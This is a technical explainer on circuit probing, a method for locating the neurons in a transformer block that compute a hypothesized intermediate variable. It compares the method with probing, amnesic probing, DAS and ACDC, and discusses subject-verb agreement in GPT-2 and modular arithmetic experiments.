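# Circuit probing: finding the parts of a transformer that compute a hypothesized variable

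## The question circuit probing was built to answer

Circuit probing is a method for testing whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, computes a quantity that a researcher has hypothesized, and for finding the weights that compute it. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick introduced it at Brown University in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying its internals.

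After the sentence opening "the keys to the cabinet", grammar requires "are", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would prefer "is". GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, might score "are" above "is" here and on hundreds of similar openings. Those scores alone would not show whether the network works out internally that the subject is plural or has stored, noun by noun, which verbs tend to follow, with no single quantity that stands for "plural".

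The subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) is a candidate intermediate variable, which is a quantity that a model may compute on the way from input to output. Lepori and colleagues chose it because any algorithm that gets subject-verb agreement right must depend on it somehow, while almost everything else about how GPT-2 predicts the next word is unknown.

### Blocks, neurons and the residual stream

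GPT-2 splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The stream passes through a series of blocks that alternate between attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Each block takes the stream as input, computes a vector and adds it to the stream. Attention blocks can bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP blocks work on one position at a time. So the stream at "cabinet" can carry the fact that "keys" is plural only if some attention block brings it there. After the last block, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

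Each block computes with matrices of weights that are fixed after training. Lepori and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one column of such a matrix. They define a circuit as any subgraph of the model's computation, but the circuits they look for are sets of neurons inside one block. The question about the keys is then whether some block has a set of neurons whose contribution to the stream above "cabinet" depends on whether the subject is plural, and whether GPT-2 starts getting the verb wrong without them.

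### Reading a variable and using it

The usual tool for a question like this is a probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from a model's internal vectors. A researcher collects the residual stream vectors at the last word of a few thousand sentence openings, labels each vector by whether the subject is singular or plural, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means that the vectors contain this information, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 uses it.

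Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a clear example in BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks in text. A linear probe could tell from the vectors in BERT's last layer whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But when they deleted that information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words did not fall (94.0% before, 94.2% after). They suspected that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the last layer, not to BERT as a whole.

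A linear probe also misses whatever the model stores in a nonlinear form. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) point out in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* that a larger probe can learn the task by itself. A high score may then reflect the probe's training more than the model's.

Elazar and colleagues call their deletion procedure amnesic probing. They train a linear classifier to predict the property, then project every vector onto the directions that the classifier ignores. If W is the classifier's weight matrix and P is the projection onto its nullspace, then WPh = 0 for every vector h, so the classifier's output no longer depends on h. They train another classifier on what remains, project again, and repeat until no linear classifier is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the vectors on to the rest of the model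 and measure how much its performance drops.

Deleting the directions that encoded fine-grained parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%, so much of the drop was due to losing the property itself. The result for syntactic dependency labels is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers, which left little of the vector to test. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting as many random directions also reduced it to 12.3%. Lepori and colleagues apply the same logic in their experiments but use a later erasure method, LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a variable with one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift).

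Researchers can also change the variable instead of erasing it. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) held a syntax probe fixed and adjusted BERT's internal vectors by gradient descent until the probe's output matched a parse they had chosen. They then fed these counterfactual embeddings into the remaining layers. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", for example, "was" fits one parse and "were" fits another. If BERT uses the syntactic information the probe detects, changing the parse should shift the probabilities it assigns to the two words to match. Tucker and colleagues found evidence of such use in the standard BERT, trained to fill in missing words, but not in a version fine-tuned to answer questions.

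A null result of this kind is hard to interpret. Gradient descent may have found a vector that changes the probe's prediction but represents nothing in the model, much as tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Amnesic probing and counterfactual embeddings test whether the model uses a variable, which a plain probe cannot do, but both rely on a probe to determine what to edit. Erasure also removes other information that correlates with the variable, and it leaves any information about the variable that the probe missed. Both methods edit vectors, so neither identifies the weights that produced the variable.

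### Testing a whole algorithm

Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts took a different approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). In causal abstraction analysis, the researcher writes a causal model of the task, which consists of variables and an equation for computing each one from the others. For a network that has learned to compute a² + b, the causal model squares a and then adds b, so a = 3 and b = 5 give 14. The researcher then runs the network on a second input where a = 4 and copies part of an internal vector from that run into the first. If the copied part holds a², the network should now output 16 + 5 = 21. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the causal model predicts.

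It is hard to know which part of the vector to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates it back. Gradient descent learns the rotation, so DAS can find a variable that is spread over many neurons. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the remaining brute-force steps of the search with learned parameters and named the result boundless DAS. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found two true-or-false variables behind its answers to a simple numerical problem.

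This is a more demanding test than erasure, because a successful swap must produce one particular new answer, not just a worse one. The researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches the network for it, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Lepori and colleagues object that the first step requires the complete causal graph, with every interaction between variables, and that nobody can supply this for predicting the next word of English.

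The objection is surely right for language modeling at large, but it seems weaker for a narrow question, to the extent that one can restrict which outputs count. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy for a causal model of a language task, with a binary variable for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal"). If one scores only "is" against "are", a causal model of agreement might need little more than the subject's number. Lepori and colleagues ran boundless DAS on their arithmetic models but not on GPT-2, so their experiments don't show how well it would have worked there. In any case, boundless DAS locates a variable in a subspace of a vector and does not identify the weights that wrote it there.

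### Starting from the behavior

Activation patching can start without a hypothesis about variables. It replaces an internal vector with one from another input and measures the change in the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the manual workflow researchers had built around it. Researchers pick a behavior, a set of prompts that brings it out and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into MLPs and attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Then they patch in values from corrupted prompts, which lack the behavior, and discard every part that turns out not to matter.

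Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It starts at the output and works back toward the input. At each unit, it cuts the incoming connections one at a time by substituting each connection's value from the corrupted run. It then measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC makes the cut permanent. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small has to continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had already found.

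One could give ACDC "the keys to the cabinet", with "the key to the cabinet" as its corrupted partner. It should return the connections that carry the difference between the two prompts to the verb prediction. Some of these would lead into the part that computes the subject's number, while others would only carry the number to the last position or turn it into a higher score for "are". ACDC does not label these roles, so the researcher has to form and test hypotheses about each component after finding the circuit. Conmy and colleagues describe their aim as "finding rather than verifying" the outline of an algorithm. Circuit probing instead starts with a named variable and looks for the neurons that compute it.

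The two lines of work are related, but the circuit probing paper makes it unclear how closely. In one sentence, Lepori and colleagues cite Conmy and colleagues and Cao and colleagues as similar prior work and describe their own approach as "optimizing a binary mask over frozen model weights". But ACDC, the method Conmy and colleagues introduced, doesn't learn a mask. They compare it with a mask-learning method adapted from Cao and colleagues, whose mask covers components such as heads and MLPs, not individual weights.

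More important for a reader of the results, the experiments of Lepori and colleagues include no head-to-head comparison with ACDC or with any other circuit discovery by activation patching. Their baselines are:

- linear and nonlinear probes, plus a linear probe trained with circuit probing's own kind of objective
- amnesic probing
- counterfactual embeddings
- boundless DAS

The paper's conclusion that circuit probing outperforms existing methods in several settings applies only to the methods in this list. Comparing it with ACDC would have taken some care, since ACDC returns connections for a behavior, while circuit probing returns neurons for a variable. But the paper could still have run both on the same agreement sentences and checked whether the heads that ACDC keeps contain the neurons that circuit probing finds.

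*MechRL* (2026) observes that automated circuit discovery methods start from scratch for every new behavior. Circuit probing similarly needs a new mask for each variable and each block.

### Where the mask came from

Cao and colleagues introduced the binary mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to keep, to this line of work as a better probe. They wanted a probe that could find a property in a model without being able to learn it independently. So they added few new parameters and searched BERT for a subnetwork (the same network with some weights set to zero) that could already do the task. Their method, subnetwork probing, learns a mask over the whole encoder (72 large matrices) while training a classification head on top. A penalty on the weights it keeps encourages a small subnetwork.

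On named-entity recognition, the task of spotting names of people, places and the like, the subnetwork probe scored 87.9 on trained BERT, against 84.8 for a conventional probe with one hidden layer. On a BERT with entirely random weights, it scored 30.8, against 53.3 for the conventional probe. This suggests that the subnetwork probe was better at finding the property in the trained model and less able to learn the task itself. For part-of-speech tagging on the random model, however, the subnetwork probe scored slightly higher than the conventional one, 71.5 to 69.2.

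Conmy and colleagues found a related weakness. When their adapted version replaced activations with zeros, it made some progress even on a network whose weights they had reset. They took this as a sign that such methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist. Circuit probing also learns a mask and sets what it discards to zero, so the same concern applies to it.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead used masks to test whether networks solve compound tasks by solving the parts separately. In one experiment, BERT-Small, a four-layer version of BERT, had to pick the odd one out of four sentences under a rule with two components, such as "the subject is singular and the verb is singular". They froze the trained network and learned a mask that kept just enough weights to apply one component while ignoring the other. Inverting the mask then removed exactly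 those weights. If the network handles the components in separate places, it should now fail to apply that component but still apply the other. They often found this pattern, in vision models as well as in BERT-Small, but for some tasks the results did not differ significantly from those of randomly initialized networks.

That experiment needed no extra classifier, since the network's own answers supplied the training signal. The researcher did have to name the components beforehand, which Lepori and colleagues list as a limit of the approach. Circuit probing has the same limit, and it also inverts the mask to test whether the model uses the variable. But its mask covers a single block and is trained to make the block's output vectors alike for inputs that share a value of the variable and unlike otherwise. The researcher can therefore look for a variable in an off-the-shelf language model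 without first training the model on an odd-one-out task.

In September 2023, *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) introduced a Python library that learns masks over the weights or neurons of GPT-2, BERT and several other models. The library includes subnetwork probing, and the code for circuit probing runs on it. The paper also distinguishes a subnetwork, which is any subset of weights or neurons, from a circuit, which is a part of the model that performs some function. The circuit probing paper uses a looser definition that drops this distinction. Training a mask yields a subnetwork, possibly an empty one, and the researcher then has to test whether it is a circuit in the stricter sense.

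The paper on circuit probing followed on 7 November 2023. Its title originally contained "Causal Variables", which was changed to "Intermediate Variables" by 17 November. "Intermediate" is a weaker claim and fits the method better, because the mask is used to find a variable that a block computes, and only removing the circuit afterward tests whether the model's behavior depends on that variable. The paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2024 and was last revised on 12 February 2025.

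## How to run circuit probing and read the result

A run of circuit probing has six steps:

1. Choose a variable and label every input with its value.
2. Choose one block and one token position.
3. Freeze the model's weights.
4. Train a binary mask over the block's neurons, so that outputs with the same label point in similar directions.
5. Score the masked block's outputs on held-out inputs.
6. Ablate the circuit (set its weights to zero) and test the whole model.

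### Variable, block and position

For subject-verb agreement, the inputs are sentence openings such as "the keys to the cabinet", each labeled "singular" or "plural". Lepori and colleagues trained each GPT-2 mask on 2,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. Every training example contained a distractor, a noun other than the subject, which helps distinguish a circuit that tracks the subject from one that tracks only the most recent noun.

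It also helps to look for variables that a competing algorithm would need. A network trained to compute a² − b² might square a and b and subtract, or it might multiply a + b by a − b. Lepori and colleagues looked for all four quantities, because finding a² is informative only if the same search could have failed to find it.

The experiment used the block's output at the last token, "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 may well compute that "keys" is plural at "keys" itself. In that case, a search at "cabinet" would find where this information arrives rather than where it originates.

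"Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing" repeated the search in every attention and MLP block of a language model, because nobody knows in advance which block computes the variable. The search used the vector that each block adds to the residual stream, since the stream also contains everything that earlier blocks wrote. This narrows down where the variable is computed but doesn't settle it, because an MLP block's output can depend on the subject's number only because an earlier attention block already brought the number to that position.

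Freezing the weights keeps training from teaching the model the variable, since the mask can only select from weights the model already had. But selecting weights is still a form of learning, as the subnetwork probe's part-of-speech score on a random BERT showed. Masking whole neurons leaves far fewer options than masking single weights, which should make it harder to assemble a variable that the model does not compute.

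During training, each input passes through the earlier blocks unmasked and then through the masked block, where the calculation stops. Training doesn't use the later blocks or the model's answer, so it doesn't favor weights whose removal would hurt the answer. The ablation in step 6 is therefore a separate test.

### The training objective

Lepori and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbors loss to group the block's outputs by label. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton had used this loss in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) to measure how much different classes overlap in a network's internal vectors.

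Take one output i from a batch and give every other output j the weight exp(−d/T), where d is the distance between i and j and T is a temperature. Nearby outputs get large weights, and a low temperature makes the distant ones count for almost nothing. Then:

pᵢ = (total weight of the other outputs with i's label) / (total weight of all other outputs)

loss = the average of −log pᵢ over the batch

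You can read pᵢ as the probability of drawing an output with the right label when nearer outputs are more likely to be drawn. Frosst and colleagues measure d as squared Euclidean distance. Lepori and colleagues use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance ignores the vectors' lengths and ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

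Suppose a batch has two singular and two plural outputs, and T is 1. In the worst arrangement for our purposes, each class has one output at (1,0) and one at (−1,0), so direction carries no information about number. From the singular output at (1,0), the other singular output is at distance 2, so its weight is e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The plural outputs are at distances 0 and 2, so their weights are 1 and 0.135. Then p = 0.135 / 1.271 ≈ 0.107, and the loss is about 2.24. By symmetry, the other three outputs have the same loss.

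If both singular outputs are instead at (1,0) and both plural outputs are at (−1,0), the same-label weight is 1 and the total is still 1.271, so p ≈ 0.787 and the loss is about 0.24 per item. This is the lowest possible loss for such a batch, since cosine distance cannot exceed 2. If the two classes were at right angles, the loss would be about 0.55.

If all four outputs were identical, p would be 1/3 and the loss about 1.10, which is higher than the loss from separating the classes but much lower than 2.24. So even in a block with no information about the variable, training can lower the loss by removing whatever makes the outputs differ. Combined with a penalty on circuit size, this can leave the circuit empty.

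The formula printed in the circuit probing paper differs from this one in that it has no logarithm and puts "cosine_dist" in the exponent without a minus sign. If "cosine_dist" means cosine distance, minimizing the printed formula would push outputs of the same class apart, which is the opposite of what the paper describes. If it means cosine similarity, the fractions are exactly those of the standard loss at temperature 1, and only the logarithm is missing. The discrepancy seems most likely to be a notation error. The logarithm matters somewhat for anyone reimplementing the method, because it makes the loss very large for an output that is close to outputs of the wrong class.

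### Training the mask

Gradient descent works by small steps and cannot flip a switch from 0 to 1. Continuous sparsification, which Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed for shrinking networks, gets around this by starting with a soft mask and gradually hardening it. Each neuron gets a trainable number s, and its weights are multiplied by

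sigmoid(βs) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs)).

Every s starts at 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, so all neurons begin at half strength. The multiplier β starts at 1 in Savarese and colleagues' schedule and grows exponentially. Lepori and colleagues raise it to 200 over 90 epochs (passes through the training data), about 6% per epoch. With s fixed at 0.05, a neuron's mask value would be 0.51 at the start, 0.67 halfway through and 0.99995 at the end. With s fixed at −0.05, the values would be 0.49, 0.33 and 0.00005. After training, a step function replaces the sigmoid and keeps only the neurons whose s is positive.

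The full objective adds a penalty of λ times the sum of all the mask values, so each unit kept increases the loss by λ. Lepori and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶ for the one-layer arithmetic models, 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 Small and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 Medium, because the penalty is summed over more units in bigger blocks. They train s with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001.

These penalties are small. At λ = 10⁻⁶, keeping 1,000 units adds 0.001 to an objective whose main term ranged from 0.24 to 2.24 in the example above. The penalty can remove neurons that don't affect the clustering, but it does little to remove a neuron that helps slightly with this variable and contributes mainly to other computations.

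Earlier mask methods drew a new random mask at every pass, so the same input could give different outputs. Savarese and colleagues found that their deterministic version trained faster and produced smaller, more accurate networks. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) also found some evidence that it finds the right neurons. In *Circuit Compositions*, they applied it to activations and recovered every neuron of known circuits that they had compiled into small transformers. However, they trained their masks to reproduce the model's output, so their result supports the optimizer but doesn't test the clustering loss.

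In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues searched over two learning rates, four starting values for s and three choices of which layers to mask. From the settings whose masks performed well enough, they kept those for which ablation best separated the two components on validation data. They estimated that this took about 2,448 GPU-hours. Circuit probing uses one fixed recipe, which takes less compute and removes the temptation to pick the mask that makes the results look best. But a low score may only mean that the recipe didn't suit that block.

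### The score and its baseline

To compute nearest-neighbor accuracy, the researcher picks one random training example for each label, runs it through the masked block and stores the output vector. The researcher then gives each held-out output the label of the closest stored vector. The accuracy is the share of these labels that are correct.

Using a single example per label is conservative, as Lepori and colleagues say. Frosst and colleagues point out that their loss can be low even when a class forms several separate clusters, as long as no cluster mixes classes. A classifier with many stored examples could label all of those clusters correctly, but with one example per label, a class scores well only if its members cluster around one direction. Relying on one example also means that an unrepresentative one can spoil the result for the whole class.

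What counts as a high score depends on the variable. The arithmetic tasks take inputs from 0 to 112 and work modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Since n and 113 − n have the same square modulo 113, the 113 possible inputs share only 57 labels. For example, 2 and 111 both square to 4, because 111² = 12,321 = 109 × 113 + 4. (The paper misprints the 2 as a 4.)

A block that produces a distinctive vector for each value of a, but never squares anything, would still score about 50% on a² just by recognizing tokens. The stored examples cover 57 of the 113 values. A test input with one of those values matches its stored vector and gets the right label. For the other 56 values, the stored vector with the right label is no closer than any other, so the predicted label is almost always wrong.

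Recognizing tokens barely helps with a + b, because each sum comes from 113 different pairs and only one of them supplies the stored vector. Chance is therefore about 1 in 113, or just under 1%. A score of 55% would be strong evidence for a + b but almost none for a².

For other variables that depend on one token, the baseline is also the number of labels divided by the number of possible tokens. For *a* modulo 29, with *a* between 0 and 112, that gives 29/113, or about 26%. A subject's number has two labels, and the baseline is the ordinary 50%.

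### Ablating the circuit

Inverting the mask sets the circuit's weights to zero and restores the rest of the block. The researcher then runs the whole model on held-out inputs and compares its accuracy with that of the intact model. In the GPT-2 experiments, Lepori and colleagues also ablate random sets of neurons from outside the circuit, each the same size as the circuit, to check that the damage is specific to removing the circuit.

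Zeroing may give later blocks inputs they never received in training. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia language models, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) instead replaced activations with their averages, which shows whether the model needs a component. They also swapped in activations from a sentence whose subject had the other number and measured how far the verb preference moved, which shows whether the component can switch the verb.

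Circuit probing can test a circuit only by ablating it. Lepori and colleagues explain that nobody yet knows how several circuits in one block combine into its single output vector, so researchers cannot replace one variable and leave the others alone. If ablation damages the model's performance, the model needs those weights, but this does not show that changing "plural" to "singular" at this point would change "are" to "is".

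### Reading the two results together

In the table, "high" means well above the baseline for that variable.

| Score | Ablation | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Harmful | The circuit's outputs distinguish the variable's values, and the model depends on these weights. This is the positive result. |
| High | Harmless | The variable is available in the block's output, but the model can do without this source. |
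| Low | Harmful | The model needs these weights for something. There is no evidence that it is this variable. |
| Low | Harmless | The search found no sign of the variable in this block at this position. |

If the score is high but the ablation does no harm, the model may never use the variable, or other blocks may also compute it and make up for the loss. Lepori and colleagues suggest the second explanation for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Medium.

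Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give an example of information that is present but not passed on. They trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook solution divides N by B to the power D, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo B. Linear probes recovered the rounded-down quotient from the vectors at the token for D with an R² of 0.96.

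They then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with values from another input. If the other input differed only in D, the model gave that input's answer 99.84% of the time. If it differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the output positions cannot have been getting it from that token. The probes in this experiment were ordinary linear probes, but a circuit probing score can mislead in the same way, because it also depends only on a block's outputs and not on how later blocks use them.

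Darade and Thorat could recover much of the same information from their networks before any training, which is a good reason to run circuit probing on an untrained copy of the model too. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues also wrote that they needed control models as well as ablations to interpret their masks.

The combination most likely to mislead is a low score with a harmful ablation, as happened with b² in the arithmetic experiments. The damage does not prove that the model uses the variable. A low score means that the outputs do not sort by the variable, so the mask has found some other set of weights, and removing an arbitrary part of a small network can easily break it. One should look at the score first and interpret the ablation only if the score is high.

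### Does the circuit do only one thing?

To conclude from a high score and a harmful ablation that the model uses the variable, we must assume that the circuit does nothing except compute that variable. Otherwise, the damage might come from losing the circuit's other functions. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be completely true, because neurons are typically polysemantic, meaning that each serves several unrelated purposes.

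The paper argues that the sparsity penalty helps exclude unrelated functions because it favors small circuits, which have less room for them. It cites earlier work on image networks suggesting that sparse circuits may be surprisingly single-purpose.

I find this defense hard to square with their own arithmetic results.

The circuits for a² and −b² contained 53.3% and 53.5% of the attention block's parameters. These add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of the parameters must belong to both circuits, and the assumption is false for those weights. The random control also can't be run when a circuit fills more than half of a block, because too few neurons remain outside it to draw a set of the same size.

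Language models may be a more favorable case. Yao and colleagues traced the main channel for agreement in the fully trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Early in training, a much more diffuse set of neurons did the same job with similar accuracy, so a circuit may not be sparse even when the behavior looks settled. A small circuit can also have more than one function, so a more direct check than sparsity is to test whether the ablated model still succeeds at a task that doesn't require the variable.

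### Why a negative result proves little

Lepori and colleagues warn that circuit probing can provide positive evidence that a real-world system implements a computation, but cannot yet show that it definitely does not. Their warning concerns social bias. For example, failing to find a circuit for a person's gender is not enough to conclude that a deployed model doesn't use gender.

Circuit probing can miss a variable that the model does compute. Each mask covers one block, so a computation spread over several blocks may not produce a high score in any of them. The variable may also be at a token position that the researcher didn't check, each of its values may form several clusters, or the mask training may have failed. Even when the score is high, the ablation test can miss the variable if the model has redundant copies of it.

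In the arithmetic experiments, Lepori and colleagues treat low scores as evidence of absence. This is more reasonable there because the models have a single layer, the possible algorithms are few, and boundless DAS provides an independent check. None of these conditions holds for a language model, where a low score is mainly a reason to look elsewhere.

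## What the arithmetic experiments found

For simple arithmetic, a researcher can list the algorithms a network might plausibly use and then check whether circuit probing identifies the right one. Lepori and colleagues trained three small models for this test. Each is a one-layer GPT-2-style transformer with a four-head attention block, an MLP block, and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

These models receive each number from 0 to 112 as a separate token with its own learned vector, and nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6. So "computing a²" has a rather narrow meaning here. A model that does it must at some point treat 7 and 106 alike, because they have the same square modulo 113. Circuit probing tests only for this sameness, because its loss uses the labels only to tell whether two inputs match. It could not distinguish a² from −a² or 2a², which match on the same pairs of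 inputs.

### Two ways to subtract squares

The first model computes a² − b² modulo 113. It takes a, b and a token for 113 as input, and outputs its answer at that last token. The model trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b and got every held-out pair right.

For a = 7 and b = 3, subtracting the squares gives 49 − 9 = 40, but (7 + 3) × (7 − 3) is also 40, so correct answers don't reveal which route the model takes. For the four candidate variables, Lepori and colleagues obtained these results in the attention block:

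| Variable | Circuit probing score | Boundless DAS | Share of block in circuit | Model accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 99% | 98% | 53.3% | 0.8% |
| −b² | 99% | 99% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| a + b | 1% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| a − b | 1% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

Ablating either of the first two circuits reduced the model's accuracy to roughly chance, which is about 0.9%. The circuits for a + b and a − b were empty, so ablating them had no effect.

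Boundless DAS supports the same conclusion. Swapping a² produced the predicted answer 98% of the time in the attention block but only 2% in the MLP block. Linear and nonlinear probes also decoded a² and −b² almost perfectly after the attention block and failed on the other two variables. The model apparently squares both numbers in the attention block and subtracts later.

The two remaining baselines did worse. Erasing a² or −b² with LEACE, the amnesic probing test, reduced accuracy to 1.8%. But erasing a + b or a − b also reduced accuracy to about 35%, although the model seems to use neither. This may be because LEACE can remove as many directions as the variable has values, minus one. That is up to 112 of the stream's 128 dimensions for a + b, but only up to 56 for a². The results still favor a² as the variable the model uses, since erasing it did more damage while potentially removing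 fewer directions. But a researcher who tested only a + b would have seen accuracy fall by about 65 points and might well have concluded that the model relies on it.

Counterfactual embeddings were uninformative. For all four variables, gradient descent could always alter a vector until a linear probe decoded the chosen value. But when the altered vectors were put back into the model, it produced the matching answer at most 1% of the time, even for a² and −b². The linear probe could not decode a + b from the original vectors, yet its output for a + b was still easy to change, which suggests that the edits exploit the probe. Lepori and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and compare the altered vectors to adversarial examples.

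They also ran a check that doesn't involve looking inside the model. They fine-tuned it separately on a² and on a + b, and compared it with a freshly initialized model trained on the same tasks. It learned a² faster than the fresh model and a + b more slowly. The second result makes sense if the model squares its inputs, because a model that treats 7 and 106 alike has to relearn to tell them apart before it can add.

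These results strongly suggest that the model squares and subtracts. It is less clear that the other route was ever a serious alternative in a network this small. Suppose the attention weights at the last token were fixed. The block's output would then be u(a) + v(b) plus a constant, where u and v are vectors that each depend on one number. If that sum depended only on a + b modulo 113, raising a by 1 would change the output by the same vector d whatever the current total was. After 113 such steps the total is back where it started, so 113d = 0, which means d = 0 and the output is the same for every total.

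Real attention weights vary with the tokens, so this doesn't prove that the block could not compute a + b. But it suggests that a² would be much easier for the block to compute, since squaring a single token only requires giving two tokens the same vector. The 1% scores for a + b and a − b are therefore correct, but they probably aren't the result of a very hard test of whether circuit probing reports circuits that don't exist, and the third experiment includes a harder one.

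### Two tasks that share a variable

The second model handles two tasks. Its input is a task marker, three numbers a, b and c, and a separator token where the model gives its answer. The answer to Task 1 depends on a modulo 29 and b modulo 31, and the answer to Task 2 depends on a modulo 29 and c modulo 23. So the tasks share one variable and each has one of its own, and the model should ignore c in Task 1 and b in Task 2.

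Circuit probing and linear probing both found each task's two relevant variables in the attention block, but not the irrelevant one. Boundless DAS also located the relevant variables there, with 93% or 94% of swaps succeeding for every relevant variable, compared with 3% or 4% in the MLP block. Nonlinear probes could also read the irrelevant variable, so some trace of the ignored number evidently reaches the last token.

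The counterfactual embeddings, built here from the nonlinear probes, failed more informatively than before. Changing the irrelevant variable should leave the model's answer unchanged, but the model kept its original answer only about 2% of the time, whichever variable the edit targeted. It also rarely gave the answer the edit implied (1.5% to 3.0%). The edits seem to have made the vector unusable in every case.

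The main purpose of the experiment was to find out whether the model computes a modulo 29 once for both tasks or separately for each, and whether the parts specific to Task 1 can be removed without hurting Task 2.

Before testing this, Lepori and colleagues inspected the circuits for the two unshared variables. A GPT-2 attention block has two main weight matrices. The first produces the queries, keys and values, which determine which positions each head reads from and what it copies. The second combines the heads' results and writes them to the residual stream. The two circuits were mostly distinct in the first matrix but overlapped almost completely in the second. In the first matrix, much of Task 1's own circuit was in one head and much of Task 2's was in another, though neither was confined to a single head.

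They then ablated only the parts of the circuits in the first matrix:

| Circuit ablated | Accuracy on Task 1 | Accuracy on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a modulo 29 (shared) | about 4% | about 4% |
| b modulo 31 (Task 1 only) | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| c modulo 23 (Task 2 only) | 48% | 4.8% |

The shared variable, a modulo 29, has two circuits because a separate mask was trained for each task. Ablating either circuit ruined both tasks. This is consistent with the model computing the variable once, since removing a copy used only for Task 1 should have spared Task 2. But removing too much of a small network would also ruin both tasks, and there was no random ablation to rule this out.

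The results for the unshared variables are better evidence because each task serves as a control for the other. Removing the circuit for b modulo 31 left Task 2 almost nine times as accurate as Task 1, so the damage was at least partly specific to Task 1. Amnesic probing on the stream after the attention block showed no such difference between the tasks. This is the clearest case in the arithmetic experiments where circuit probing found something that the rival methods did not.

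Still, calling this model "modular" would overstate the separation. A clean separation would have left the other task untouched, but Task 2 retained only 28.1%. The researchers also decided to ablate just one matrix after seeing where the circuits overlapped. This was sensible, because deleting output weights that both tasks need would probably have ruined both, but it means the table covers the part of the block where a separation was most likely to appear. The near-total overlap in the other matrix is as much evidence against modularity as the table is for it. A fairer test would have been to train a second model and apply the same rule without first checking where its circuits overlapped.

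### A variable that forms before the model generalizes

The third experiment follows one variable through training. The model learns a² + b modulo 113 from a third of the possible pairs, about 4,250. That is few enough to produce grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later, often suddenly. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose slowly for the first 10,000 epochs, then quickly, and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

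Modular addition is the best-known setting for this. In *Paper Replication Walkthrough*, the interpretability researcher Nanda trains a small transformer that groks, then reverse-engineers the trigonometric algorithm it has learned. The original research by Nanda and several co-authors found that the circuit behind the generalizing solution forms gradually, even though test accuracy jumps. Lepori and colleagues point out that this finding required working out the whole algorithm first, and they wanted to see whether naming a single variable would be enough.

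The researchers trained masks for a² at checkpoints throughout training. The score rose steadily and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, when the model still did poorly on new pairs. Boundless DAS, run at the same stages, also showed a² becoming causally important in the attention block as training progressed. Linear probes, however, could decode a² almost from the beginning.

So the squaring is mostly in place before the model generalizes. The paper describes the squaring circuit as the one that allows the model to generalize, which seems too strong. To answer correctly, the model also has to carry b to the last token and add it to a² modulo 113. Nanda's model grokked on addition alone, so the addition step may well account for the remaining delay. Circuit probing could not settle this without a further hypothesis about how the model adds. The paper also describes only one model for this task,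 and the timing could differ in another.

Similar jumps occur on harder arithmetic. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) trained four-layer encoder–decoder models to compute powers modulo c. Their accuracy rose abruptly and at the same time for whole families of related moduli, such as the multiples of 23. Circuit probing could check whether a shared variable, perhaps the remainder modulo 23, forms in the model before such a jump.

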